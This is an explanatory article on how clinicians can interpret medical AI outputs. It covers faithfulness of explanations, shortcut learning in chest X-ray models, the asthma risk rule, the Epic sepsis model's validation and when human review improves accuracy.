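# Interpretability of AI outputs for clinical reviewers

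## What does it mean for a clinician to interpret an AI output?

Interpretability, in medical artificial intelligence (AI), is the degree to which a person can understand how a system arrived at its output. It matters to hospitals because they often ask a clinician to check an AI output before it affects a patient. These systems learn statistical patterns from earlier patients' scans, laboratory values and records, and many do far more arithmetic than anyone could follow. *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (Brown, Oguss and colleagues, 2026) cites an American Medical Association survey in which about 66% of physicians used some form of machine learning in late 2024.

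A 71-year-old man is in hospital with acute respiratory failure and cannot breathe adequately without a ventilator or a high flow of oxygen. The physician on duty has a chest X-ray, some blood results and one line of output from an AI model: "pneumonia, 82%". The cause could also be heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). Pneumonia is treated with antibiotics, heart failure with diuretics and COPD with steroids. Clinicians faced cases much like this one in a University of Michigan experiment that Malcom and Smith describe in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

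*Combining chest X-rays and electronic health record (EHR) data using machine learning* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2021) describes a model for this task built from the data of 1,618 Michigan patients. A neural network, a long chain of simple calculations whose settings come from training, reduces the X-ray to a set of numbers. The model combines these with 326 yes-or-no facts from the patient's record and outputs a probability for each disease. To label the training data, physicians read each patient's full chart afterwards and rated how likely each disease was as a primary cause. The 82% therefore estimates the chance that such physicians would name pneumonia, and they agreed with one another on pneumonia only 78% of the time. The probabilities for the other diseases can total more than the remaining 18%, because a patient can have two of the diseases at once, as about one in ten did.

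### What the physician could want to know

The most obvious question the physician could ask is which findings contributed to the 82%. The answer might be a white patch in the right lower lung, a raised procalcitonin (a blood marker of bacterial infection), or something unrelated to pneumonia. Developers often answer with a heat map, or saliency map, which is a coloured overlay marking the image regions that, according to the method, influenced the output. For laboratory values and vital signs, they use feature attribution, which assigns each input a number for how much it raised or lowered the output.

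The physician might also wonder how certain the prediction is. A probability expresses a kind of certainty, but it does not show whether the model was trained on enough similar patients, or whether this man's data are noisy or incomplete. *What Clinicians Want* (Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues, 2019) treats these as separate sources of uncertainty.

Whether the model suits this patient depends partly on what information it lacks. The Michigan model has no access to the man's account of his symptoms, the physical examination, his earlier diagnoses or his treatment so far. It uses only the latest value of each measurement, so two days of steadily falling blood pressure look the same as one low reading. The physician can see all of this. The model may also depend on a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the answer in the training data but has no medical bearing on it. Jabbour and colleagues noticed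 that their model focused on pacemakers when it estimated heart failure. A pacemaker is a sign of past heart trouble but doesn't show that the heart is failing now, so a man with a pacemaker and a chest infection could get too high an estimate for heart failure.

Interpreting an output can also mean understanding what would change it. A counterfactual explanation gives altered inputs that would have led to a different output. Brown and colleagues showed nurses and physicians such explanations for a model that estimates the risk of death or transfer to intensive care within 24 hours. In one example, a lower heart rate, slower breathing, less delivered oxygen and a higher blood pressure would have taken the patient out of the top 5% of risk. Clinicians have to read this as a description of how the model calculates risk, because turning down the patient's oxygen would lower the score but could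 seriously harm the patient.

Clinicians do ask for this kind of information. Tonekaboni and colleagues interviewed ten intensive care and emergency clinicians in Toronto about hypothetical warning systems. The clinicians wanted to know the features behind an output, its certainty and the situations in which the model falls short, and they overwhelmingly said overall accuracy was not enough. In *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* (2023), Wysocki, Davies and colleagues found that 22 of 23 health professionals wanted to know a model's uncertainty and 20 wanted the contributing features, but they were much less interested in the mathematics behind the model. Both groups were small, and the Toronto interviewers chose people who already knew such tools. What clinicians ask for may also differ from what helps them make good decisions.

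### Who reviews, and what they review

The physician at this bedside is a qualified reviewer, meaning a person with the training and authority to accept, change or reject an AI output before it affects care. Other examples are a radiologist who gives the same X-ray a second reading, a pathologist who signs a report that an AI system helped to prepare, and a member of a committee, such as a tumour board, that decides treatment jointly. A student who fully understands the output but cannot overrule it does not qualify under this definition, although regulators have their own definitions of human review. Reviewers' needs differ. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, a review article, suggests that an endoscopist may need the location of a lesion and the features of competing diagnoses, while a pathologist may need evidence they can trace in the tissue.

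Clinical reviewers do case review, which means checking one output for one patient. Model audit means examining how a model behaves across many cases, before or during use. It is normally the job of a governance programme, meaning the committees, rules and checks that a health organisation uses to approve, oversee and withdraw AI systems.

The pacemaker example shows how auditing a model differs from interpreting one of its outputs. An auditor would compare the model's results in heart failure patients with and without pacemakers, and might find that it misses the disease more often in those without. The physician needs to know whether a pacemaker raised the estimate for this man. The physician can learn from an audit to look for a pacemaker, but not how much the device affected this man's estimate. A physician who sees one patient at a time would also struggle to notice a fault that appears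 only across hundreds of patients.

*Data-driven prediction of continuous renal replacement therapy survival*, a study of patients on round-the-clock dialysis, contains a typical audit. The developers ranked the model's inputs by importance over the whole test set and within each type of right and wrong output. They also trained a second model to predict when the first would be wrong. All of this can be done without a clinician waiting for an answer. In *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M) for AI-powered clinical decision support*, Brankovic, Cook and colleagues (2025) also separate explanations of single outputs from explanations of the whole model. Under their checklist, clinicians rate whether an explanation makes sense for a single patient, and explanations of the whole model are used to look for bias, such as an outsized weight on age or race.

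### What the accuracy figures measure

Developers test a model on patients whose data they did not use to train it. Jabbour and colleagues held back a fifth of their patients, about 324 people, of whom 32% had pneumonia. Held-out accuracy, or aggregate accuracy, is the model's average performance across such test cases. Its simplest form is the share of outputs that are correct.

Scaled to 100 patients in the Michigan results, the model flags roughly 26 of the 32 who have pneumonia and clears roughly 41 of the 68 who do not. Its sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom it flags, is 81%, and its specificity, the share of people without the disease whom it clears, is 60%. The model is right about 67 of the 100 patients, but 27 of the 53 it flags do not have pneumonia. The team had set the cut-off, the probability above which an output counts as "pneumonia", so that about half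 of the flagged patients would have it. A higher cut-off would raise fewer false alarms but miss more cases.

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC, measures a model's performance across all possible cut-offs. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher output than a randomly chosen patient without it. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, as Barbosa, Carvalho and colleagues (2026) note in *Explainable AI in Healthcare*. The pneumonia model reached 0.79, which is respectable for a hard diagnosis and means it would rank about 79 of 100 such pairs correctly. Among patients whose charts at least three physicians had read, the model scored 0.74 and a randomly selected physician 0.75.

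Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 82 of every 100 patients with an output of about 82% will have pneumonia. AUROC does not measure calibration because it depends only on the order of the outputs. Halving every probability would turn 82% into 41% but leave the AUROC unchanged. A model can therefore have a high AUROC and imperfect calibration. *Artificial intelligence for detecting acute heart failure on chest CT* reports AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.96 in breathless patients for a model whose probabilities matched the outcomes less well than they should have. Jabbour and colleagues rated the calibration of their models as fair. Even with perfect calibration, about 18 of every 100 patients with an output of about 82% would not have pneumonia.

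### Interpretable models and post hoc explanations

A model is interpretable if a trained person can follow its actual calculation. A simple example is a bedside score that assigns points for fast breathing and low oxygen saturation, with a total that the clinician compares with a table. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) calls a model "simulatable" if a person can inspect it as a whole and work out its output for a given input. Other models are interpretable in a looser sense. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that no all-purpose definition can exist because what people can follow differs from field to field. Usually the designer constrains the form of the model, for example by allowing only a few variables or requiring that the estimated risk never fall as a certain measurement rises.

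A post hoc explanation is an account of an opaque model's output, produced afterward by a separate method. Examples include heat maps over neural networks and the counterfactuals that Brown and colleagues tested. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) separates the question "how does the model work?" from the one post hoc explanations address, "what else can the model tell me?" The distinction is not absolute, but it affects what a reviewer can check. A physician can redo the sum in a points score and find the item that decided the result, whereas a physician reading a heat map has to question both the model and the method that explains it.

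Explanations also differ in whether they cover one output (local) or the model as a whole (global). Jabbour and colleagues produced a global ranking for pneumonia by shuffling each laboratory and bedside measurement among the test patients and recording how far the AUROC fell. Oxygen levels, procalcitonin and troponin (a marker of heart muscle damage) ranked among the most important. The 71-year-old's 82% may have come about quite differently. For example, physicians may not have measured his procalcitonin. The model records a missing test as missing, and this can affect the output because physicians tend to order the test when they suspect an infection. Only a local explanation could show whether this affected his result.

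Authors define "interpretability" and "explainability" differently. Borra, Dey and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, reserve "interpretability" for models that are transparent by design and "explainability" for post hoc methods. Barbosa and colleagues use "interpretability" for how clear a model's inner functioning is and "explainability" for how methods provide explanations that physicians can understand. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, treat the words as synonyms. For Wysocki and colleagues, the reader does the interpreting, by translating an explanation into terms he or she can understand. From here on, "interpretable model" and "post hoc explanation" keep the meanings given above. Interpreting an output means understanding it well enough to decide whether to accept, change or reject it for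 the patient at hand, whichever kind of model or explanation helps the reviewer do so.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Suppose the heat map for the 71-year-old highlights the right lower lung, where the physician also sees a white patch. The explanation is convincing, but the patch may not have produced the 82%. Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) states that plausibility does not depend on the model being right. For example, when the Michigan models made a wrong diagnosis, their heat maps still highlighted appropriate parts of the chest.

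An explanation can closely reproduce a model's outputs and still be unfaithful. Rudin gives an example from criminal justice, where models predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Such a model may use age and criminal history but never race. Because both correlate with race in the data, an explanation based on race could match the model's predictions fairly well, and a judge would then read that race was the reason. A faithful explanation can also seem implausible. If a model's estimate of heart failure rested on a pacemaker, the physician would consider that a poor reason, but a report of it would be the most useful explanation to have. The dangerous explanations are those that are plausible but unfaithful. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) warns that they may deceive users into believing that a model follows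 a rationale it does not.

Clinicians can judge whether an explanation is plausible, but they cannot tell by looking at it whether it is faithful to how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that anyone who understood the model well enough to check this would not need the explanation. Better decisions do not prove faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words in a text when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would do better with this system than without it, because the explanation looks sensible exactly when the output is correct, yet the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. A hospital might still reasonably want such a system, which is a good reason to measure usefulness and faithfulness separately.

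Researchers test faithfulness by experimenting on the model. In an erasure test, they remove the parts of the input that the explanation ranks highest, say by covering a patch on the X-ray, and check whether the output changes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes all such tests as proxies that rely on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness. Rudin argues that faithfulness is also limited in principle, because an explanation that matched an opaque model completely would be the model, and nobody would need the original. She concludes that high-stakes decisions call for interpretable models. Jacovi and Goldberg draw a milder conclusion, that researchers should ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given task or type of input. They add that the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" also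 needs testing. This caution matters much more for neural networks with built-in explanations than for a points score that anyone can add up.

### Reliance, and when errors cost most

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion too readily, or to miss what the system did not flag. Wysocki and colleagues wrote two test cases to detect it in clinicians using CORONET, a model that helps to decide whether to admit cancer patients who have COVID-19. The model's recommendation is based only on how severe the COVID-19 is. In one case, an invented patient had kidney failure and tumour lysis syndrome, in which dying cancer cells release dangerous amounts of their contents into the blood, three days after chemotherapy. CORONET would have recommended sending him home. A clinician should admit him anyway, and the most important fact for that decision is that the model does not account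 for these other conditions.

Appropriate reliance means following the system when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong, so neither blanket trust nor blanket distrust qualifies. In *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses*, an AI system and nine physicians checked chest X-rays for signs of acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe inflammation of the lungs. The system was right 84.7% of the time and the physicians 80.8%. Physicians who overrode the system at every disagreement would still be right 80.8% of the time, and those who never overrode it would be right 84.7% of the time. To do better than 84.7%, a reviewer has to recognise which disagreements are the system's errors.

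When a clinician misjudges whether to rely on an AI output, how much it matters depends on the decision. A context is high-consequence when an error can do severe or irreversible harm, there is little time to decide, and no later check would catch the mistake. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) contrasts high-stakes decisions, where even one false negative or false positive could be too many, with the low-stakes uses around which the field developed, such as online advertising.

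Real cases meet some of these conditions and not others. The man in respiratory failure could come to serious harm from the wrong initial treatment, and his physician cannot wait long, but further tests and his response to antibiotics will provide some check on the decision. When a pathology report leads to the removal of an organ, there is usually more time to decide but no way to correct a mistake afterwards. Lack of time also limits how useful an explanation can be. Brankovic and colleagues caution that counterfactual explanations may be impractical in intensive care, where they can add to a clinician's mental load. Reviewers may therefore have the least time to study the reasons for an output in the settings where a wrong one would do the most harm.

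## What does good accuracy on test data leave unknown?

The Michigan model was right about pneumonia for about 67 of every 100 test patients, but the physician cannot tell from that average whether the model is wrong about the 71-year-old man. The average may not even give his chance of a wrong output, because errors often cluster in particular kinds of patient.

Overall accuracy on test data doesn't show how accurate a model is for a particular group of patients. Suppose 100 of 1,000 test patients are on dialysis, and a model is right for 900 of the 1,000. It could be right for 90% of the patients on dialysis and 90% of the others. It could also be right for only 36 of the 100 patients on dialysis and 864 of the 900 others (96%), in which case its output for a dialysis patient is probably wrong.

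A hospital can find such a group by scoring it separately, but someone has to think of it first. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes how this could happen with pneumothorax, which is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors treat it with a chest tube, and in a large public collection from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), many of the X-rays with pneumothorax already show the tube. A model trained on them might detect the tube instead of the air. It could do well on average and still miss new emergency patients, who have no tube yet and most need the diagnosis. Scoring the X-rays with and without tubes separately would reveal the problem. Testing at another hospital might not, since doctors there use chest tubes too.

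An average accuracy figure also combines different kinds of error. Patil, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Decision-Making*, point out that a missed tumour delays treatment, while a false alarm can lead to an unnecessary biopsy. They recommend judging diagnostic systems by type of error and clinical context as well as by overall figures.

Even separate scores are only as reliable as the test data. Developers usually split the test data off from the data they collected for training, so the two sets share their origin, structure and bias, as *Ensemble localized patch residual convolution neural networks for pneumonia detection* (2026) notes. If the training data are misleading, the test data will be misleading in the same way.

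### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project across several institutions that compared machine learning methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die. The researchers wanted hospitals to admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk ones at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple weighted sum of the inputs. But the researchers decided that the networks were too risky to use on patients.

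The reason came from a less accurate method that produced readable if-then rules. One rule was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying than other patients. This is medically backwards, because asthma makes pneumonia much more dangerous for patients who stay out of hospital. But the pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died.

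A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit would have sent asthmatic patients home without the care that had kept their risk low. The prediction would then no longer have been accurate for them.

Held-out data could not reveal this error. The dataset that Caruana and colleagues later reused has 14,199 patients, 9,847 for training and 4,352 for testing. The asthmatic patients in the test set had received the same intensive care as those in the training set and had survived just as often. A model that rated them as low risk would therefore score better than one that rated them as high risk, even though a physician would want the high rating. More test patients would only have confirmed the pattern, as would data from another hospital that also gave asthmatic patients intensive care. To expose the error, the researchers would have needed data on many asthmatic patients whom doctors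 had sent home, and Caruana and colleagues note that changing patients' care to collect such data is usually unethical.

The researchers found the fault because they could read the rule. They reasoned that the neural networks must have learned the same pattern, but they did not examine the networks to confirm it. They knew several ways to repair it, such as retraining without the asthmatic patients, but they worried that the networks might contain similar errors that nobody had noticed. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also receive more aggressive treatment, and a network might then rate pregnancy as protective. The project went ahead with logistic regression, which had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but the researchers could correct that error by changing one weight.

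Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model, which adds up a separate contribution from each input and from a few pairs of inputs. Its AUROC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.849 for the better of two opaque methods. The asthma pattern appeared again. The graphs also showed lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, two patterns the original project had missed. The researchers suspected that these patients had also received earlier or more aggressive care, but wanted to investigate before removing anything. They also found that about 91% of patients had a recorded heart rate of zero, apparently because zero stood for "normal" or "not measured", and that nobody had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. The test patients' records followed the same convention, so this flaw could not be detected from the accuracy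 figure.

Reading a model has limits too. Physicians recognised the asthma rule as wrong because they already knew how dangerous asthma is. Caruana and colleagues could not explain a small jump in risk at age 67, which might reflect retirement, a change of insurance or a coincidence in the data. Caruana (2017) argued in a talk that even a model with an AUROC of 0.95 is not safe to use unless a human expert can understand and edit it. The asthma case supports giving that ability to the people who approve a model. It is weaker evidence that every bedside reviewer needs an explanation, since one careful audit could have removed the rule for everyone. If the audit had missed the rule, though, a physician who saw "asthma: lowers risk" beside an asthmatic patient's output would have had a good reason to reject that output.

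### Shortcuts and new hospitals

Some faults show up when a model is tested on data from elsewhere. In a study of 158,323 X-rays, Zech and colleagues trained neural networks to detect pneumonia using images from the NIH and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. A network trained on data from both reached an AUROC of 0.931 on held-out X-rays from those hospitals but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

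Much of the pneumonia network's combined AUROC of 0.931 came from differences between the hospitals rather than signs of disease in the lungs. About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays were labelled as pneumonia, against about 1% of those from the NIH. Zech and colleagues calculated that ranking every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one would be enough to give an AUROC of 0.861. A second network, which they trained to identify the hospital, was correct for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from each, partly because of the metal tokens that technicians use to mark left and right. When the team tested the pneumonia network on each hospital separately, so that identifying the hospital couldn't help, its AUROC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. Even with the same patients and equipment, a radiologist at either hospital would have had a much weaker tool than the combined figure suggested.

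The team tested this explanation by choosing samples with different rates of pneumonia. With a rate of 5% at both Mount Sinai and the NIH, the AUROC was 0.739 on held-out data and 0.732 in Indiana. With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it rose to 0.899 on held-out data and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The shortcut improved the test result but made the model worse elsewhere. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 X-rays there showed pneumonia. The team also found no significant drop in performance in two of the five comparisons between familiar and new hospitals.

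Testing in Indiana was enough to catch this fault, but a shortcut inside one hospital is harder to find. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41% against 33%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and one stored its images with the colours inverted. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images themselves. If a pneumonia model used such differences, moving or replacing a scanner could change its outputs even if the patients stayed the same.

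During the COVID-19 pandemic, many developers took X-rays of infected patients from one source and X-rays of uninfected patients from another, which created almost ideal conditions for shortcuts. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) reproduced this approach in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. Their first dataset combined 408 positive X-rays, mostly from journal figures and websites, with 112,120 negative ones from the NIH. Their second came entirely from the Valencia region of Spain, and they expected it to have fewer problems. Models trained on either dataset had AUROCs above 0.99 on held-out X-rays from the same dataset, but only 0.70 to 0.76 on X-rays from the other.

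The researchers then investigated which parts of the X-rays the models were using. Heat maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often side markers, arrows and the edges of the image. To check whether the side markers affected the output, the researchers swapped them between a positive and a negative X-ray. The model's estimated chance of COVID-19 for the negative X-ray rose from about one in a million to about 50%. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. This experiment is stronger evidence than the heat maps because it shows directly that the marker changed the output.

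Testing at new hospitals showed the drop in performance but could not expose every shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and the direction from which the X-ray was taken, at new hospitals as well. If men tested positive more often at both the old and the new hospital, a model that used sex as a clue would keep part of its accuracy for a reason unrelated to the lungs. The researchers concluded that only a minority of their models' performance came from real signs of COVID-19, and that explanation methods should be a prerequisite for clinical use. Their evidence supports examining models before use, as they did, but they did not test whether a physician who sees one heat map at a time could find the same faults.

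Better data can prevent some of these problems. In *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek told Physics World that every hospital in a study should contribute both positive and negative cases. Researchers can also check a dataset for shortcuts before training a diagnostic model on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports that image sharpness and contrast predicted the diagnosis in COVIDx, an early open collection by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. Those three collections could still contain other shortcuts.

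More recent work still treats the problem as unsolved. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) names shortcut learning as a major reason reviewers found no clinically viable COVID-19 imaging models a year into the pandemic. The 2026 pneumonia study mentioned above, however, reports that a model trained on X-rays from a medical centre in Guangzhou was 93% accurate on a separate dataset. This makes it less likely that the model relies on a shortcut found only in the Guangzhou data, but it could still be using one that both datasets share.

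### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs, and patients are more likely to survive if treatment starts early. Epic Systems, which makes electronic record software, sells a model that recalculates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. The company built the first version from more than 400,000 patient encounters between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

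*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUROC of 0.63. Epic's own documents gave 0.76 to 0.83, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. The model produced alerts in 6,971 stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis. About one alert in eight was correct. This poor performance is hard to see from overall accuracy, the share of stays the model classified correctly. That share was about 80%, but a system that never produced an alert would have reached 93%.

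Part of the gap between the two AUROCs came from different definitions of sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the study's senior author says Epic's analysis was not wrong but identified sepsis from billing codes alone, which he considers imprecise. The years between Epic's data and Michigan's may also have contributed, although the study could not isolate their effect.

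The model's inputs were probably another problem. The first version used antibiotics as a predictor, and doctors often give antibiotics because they already suspect an infection, so the model could score well by picking up the doctors' suspicions. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later analysis that used only data from before patients received tests or treatment. On those data the model did no better than chance. As with asthma, clinicians' earlier decisions had become part of the prediction. Unlike the asthma fault, testing can find this one if evaluators count only predictions made before the clinicians acted. Someone who read the list of inputs could have questioned the use of antibiotics even sooner.

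*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the first version's AUROC at other hospitals ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own past data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it in 227,091 encounters at four health systems. Its AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version. The AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90 when measured against the moment clinicians first showed signs of suspecting sepsis, so the new version seems to depend much less on their suspicions.

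The better figures still leave much unknown to a reviewer. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan had to set the alert at a score of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia had to set it at 37. A score of 25 would therefore trigger an alert at Michigan but not at Emory. At these settings, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. On Epic's advice, the evaluation also left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis within the first hour and had no blood count yet. They made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site, and the AUROC does not cover them. More than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

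### What a reviewer has to add

A reviewer can correct a model's wrong outputs but can also spoil its correct ones. Let p be the share of outputs that are correct, h the rate at which the reviewer changes correct outputs to wrong ones, and d the rate at which the reviewer changes wrong outputs to correct ones. After review, the share of correct decisions is:

p(1 − h) + (1 − p)d

The first part counts the correct outputs that survive the review, and the second counts the errors that the reviewer repairs. Review improves on the model alone only if this total is greater than p. Subtracting p from both sides leaves (1 − p)d > ph, which is the same as:

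d/h > p/(1 − p)

If a model is right 75% of the time, review improves accuracy only if the reviewer corrects wrong outputs at more than 3 times the rate at which he or she spoils correct ones. The ratio must exceed 9 for a model that is right 90% of the time and about 32 for one that is right 97% of the time.

Suppose a reviewer knows only that a model is 90% accurate, and overrides a tenth of its yes-or-no outputs at random. The reviewer then overrides 10% of the correct outputs (h) and 10% of the wrong ones (d), and accuracy falls from 90% to 82%. A reviewer with no other information should accept every output, which makes the review pointless. To do better, the reviewer needs information about the individual case that makes an override more likely when the model is wrong. This could come from the patient, such as a symptom the model has no access to, or from the model's reasons, such as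 the asthma rule. The formula is the same for both sources, so an explanation is worth having only if it raises d by enough to make up for any rise in h.

The required ratio also depends on whether the model gave an alert. In the 2021 sepsis study, about 12% of alerts and 95% of non-alerts were correct, so the required ratio was about 0.14 for alerts and 17 for non-alerts. A clinician could have improved overall accuracy by rejecting alerts fairly freely, but would have needed very good evidence about the patient to improve it by overruling non-alerts.

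Review also becomes harder to justify as a model improves, because the reviewer has fewer errors to correct and more chances to change a correct output to a wrong one. If a model is right 97% of the time, a reviewer who wrongly changes 5% of its correct outputs adds almost 5 errors per 100 cases and can remove at most 3. Even a reviewer who caught every error could wrongly change no more than about 3% of the correct outputs without lowering overall accuracy. Experiments are needed to find out whether clinicians can stay within such limits, with or without explanations.

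A hospital that uses this formula needs its own value for p. Zech and colleagues set cut-offs that would catch about 95% of pneumonia cases. At those cut-offs, their combined network was right on 73% of held-out X-rays from the two training hospitals but on only 24% in Indiana, where almost nobody had pneumonia and most of the outputs were false alarms. This drop in accuracy would lower the required ratio from 2.7 to 0.3. If the Indiana hospital relied on the original test result, it could conclude that review was hardly worthwhile, even though review was needed more there than at the training hospitals.

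The formula also weights all mistakes equally and omits review time. If leaving an error uncorrected does ten times as much harm as wrongly changing a correct output, the ratio required at 97% accuracy falls from about 32 to 3.2. In a sepsis warning system, a reviewer who catches more cases could therefore be worthwhile even if they lower overall accuracy.

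## Is well-tested accuracy enough without an explanation?

A hospital could respond to faults like the asthma rule by testing AI systems more thoroughly, without asking for explanations. Several philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists recommend roughly this. Their opponents agree on thorough testing but think clinicians also need to understand a system's outputs.

### The argument from drugs

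In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London made an influential case for relying on tests, which Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023) summarize but disagree with in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*. London argues that medicine is right to use treatments once they are shown to work, even if nobody knows how, and that the same reasoning applies to accurate but opaque models. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and nobody is yet certain why lithium steadies patients' moods. If a hospital picks a less accurate model because it is easier to understand, some patients will get a wrong diagnosis that the more accurate model would have avoided. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice" unless there is concrete assurance of other benefits to offset this harm.

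The history of medicine gives this argument some support. Surgeons long treated breast cancer with radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would stop the cancer returning, but trials eventually showed that this theory was wrong. Patients may also share London's priorities. Hatherley and colleagues cite a study of citizens' juries in which participants were less likely to put interpretability above accuracy in healthcare than in other settings.

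London's approach also suggests a reply to the asthma case, which is that hospitals should use a model only for decisions on which someone has tested it, and nobody had tested the rule for choosing whom to treat at home. But such a test would have put asthmatic patients at risk, and reading the rule did not. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) makes the more general point that explanations can help developers discard a clinically implausible model before a trial begins.

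### What a drug trial fixes

A trial is a good guide to later use only if later patients receive much the same thing as the trial patients. A lithium tablet contains the same compound years after its trial, but a company can change a model with a software update. The second version of Epic's sepsis model, for example, did much better than the first. An update could also make a model worse, and the original trial would not show this.

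New hospitals are a problem for drugs too, because patients in ordinary clinics often differ from those in trials. But human biology varies much less between hospitals than scanners, record-keeping and treatment habits do, and a model can depend on all three. The first Epic model did far better at some hospitals than at others. An explanation might show that a model relies on something local, such as a side marker on an X-ray, but only a local test can measure how much accuracy the model has lost at the new hospital.

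A diagnostic output also differs from a drug in that it does nothing for a patient until someone acts on it, while a drug acts on the body whatever the prescriber believes about its mechanism. Hatherley and colleagues quote the philosopher Thomas Grote's conclusion that better diagnostic accuracy is not enough to infer better patient outcomes. Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021), in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, oppose a general requirement for explanations but accept this point. They want regulators to ask how a system performs when its intended users use it, with well-designed clinical trials for at least some higher-risk devices. They also note that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared most medical AI devices through a route that does not usually require a clinical trial. A hospital that accepts test results in place of explanations therefore needs to check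 which tests the developer ran.

Cinà and colleagues prefer to compare AI with a radiography machine. Only specialists may operate one, and they need some knowledge of its inner workings because it can fail in ways they have to control. This comparison is closer than the one with a drug. But radiographers learn in training how the machine works and when it goes wrong, and do not receive a separate explanation with each image. The comparison is therefore a better argument for teaching reviewers about a model's weaknesses than for the usual requirement of explaining every output.

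The drug analogy is weakest for the reviewer's task. A doctor can prescribe lithium without judging beforehand whether it will fail for this patient, because the doctor can watch the response and change course. A qualified reviewer has to judge whether each AI output is wrong before it affects care. Babic and colleagues liken medical AI to a credence good, something people use because they trust whoever vouches for it, as physicians trust FDA-approved drugs without knowing the trials. That trust could justify adopting a system, but it doesn't help a reviewer decide when to overrule an output. Someone who knows only a model's average accuracy should accept every output, as the formula in the previous section implies. A hospital that relies on testing alone must therefore either give up case review or ensure that reviewers have other evidence about the patient.

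### The risk of false understanding

Babic and colleagues mainly criticize post hoc explanations, because the reasons given may not be the ones behind the output. Clinicians may still feel that they understand the model, which Babic and colleagues call "ersatz understanding". They add that changing a few pixels can produce a very different explanation, and that people tend to turn explanations into stories that fit what they already believe. After an accident, a post hoc explanation could even mislead investigators. If regulators allowed only models that post hoc methods can approximate well, they might rule out some of the most accurate ones.

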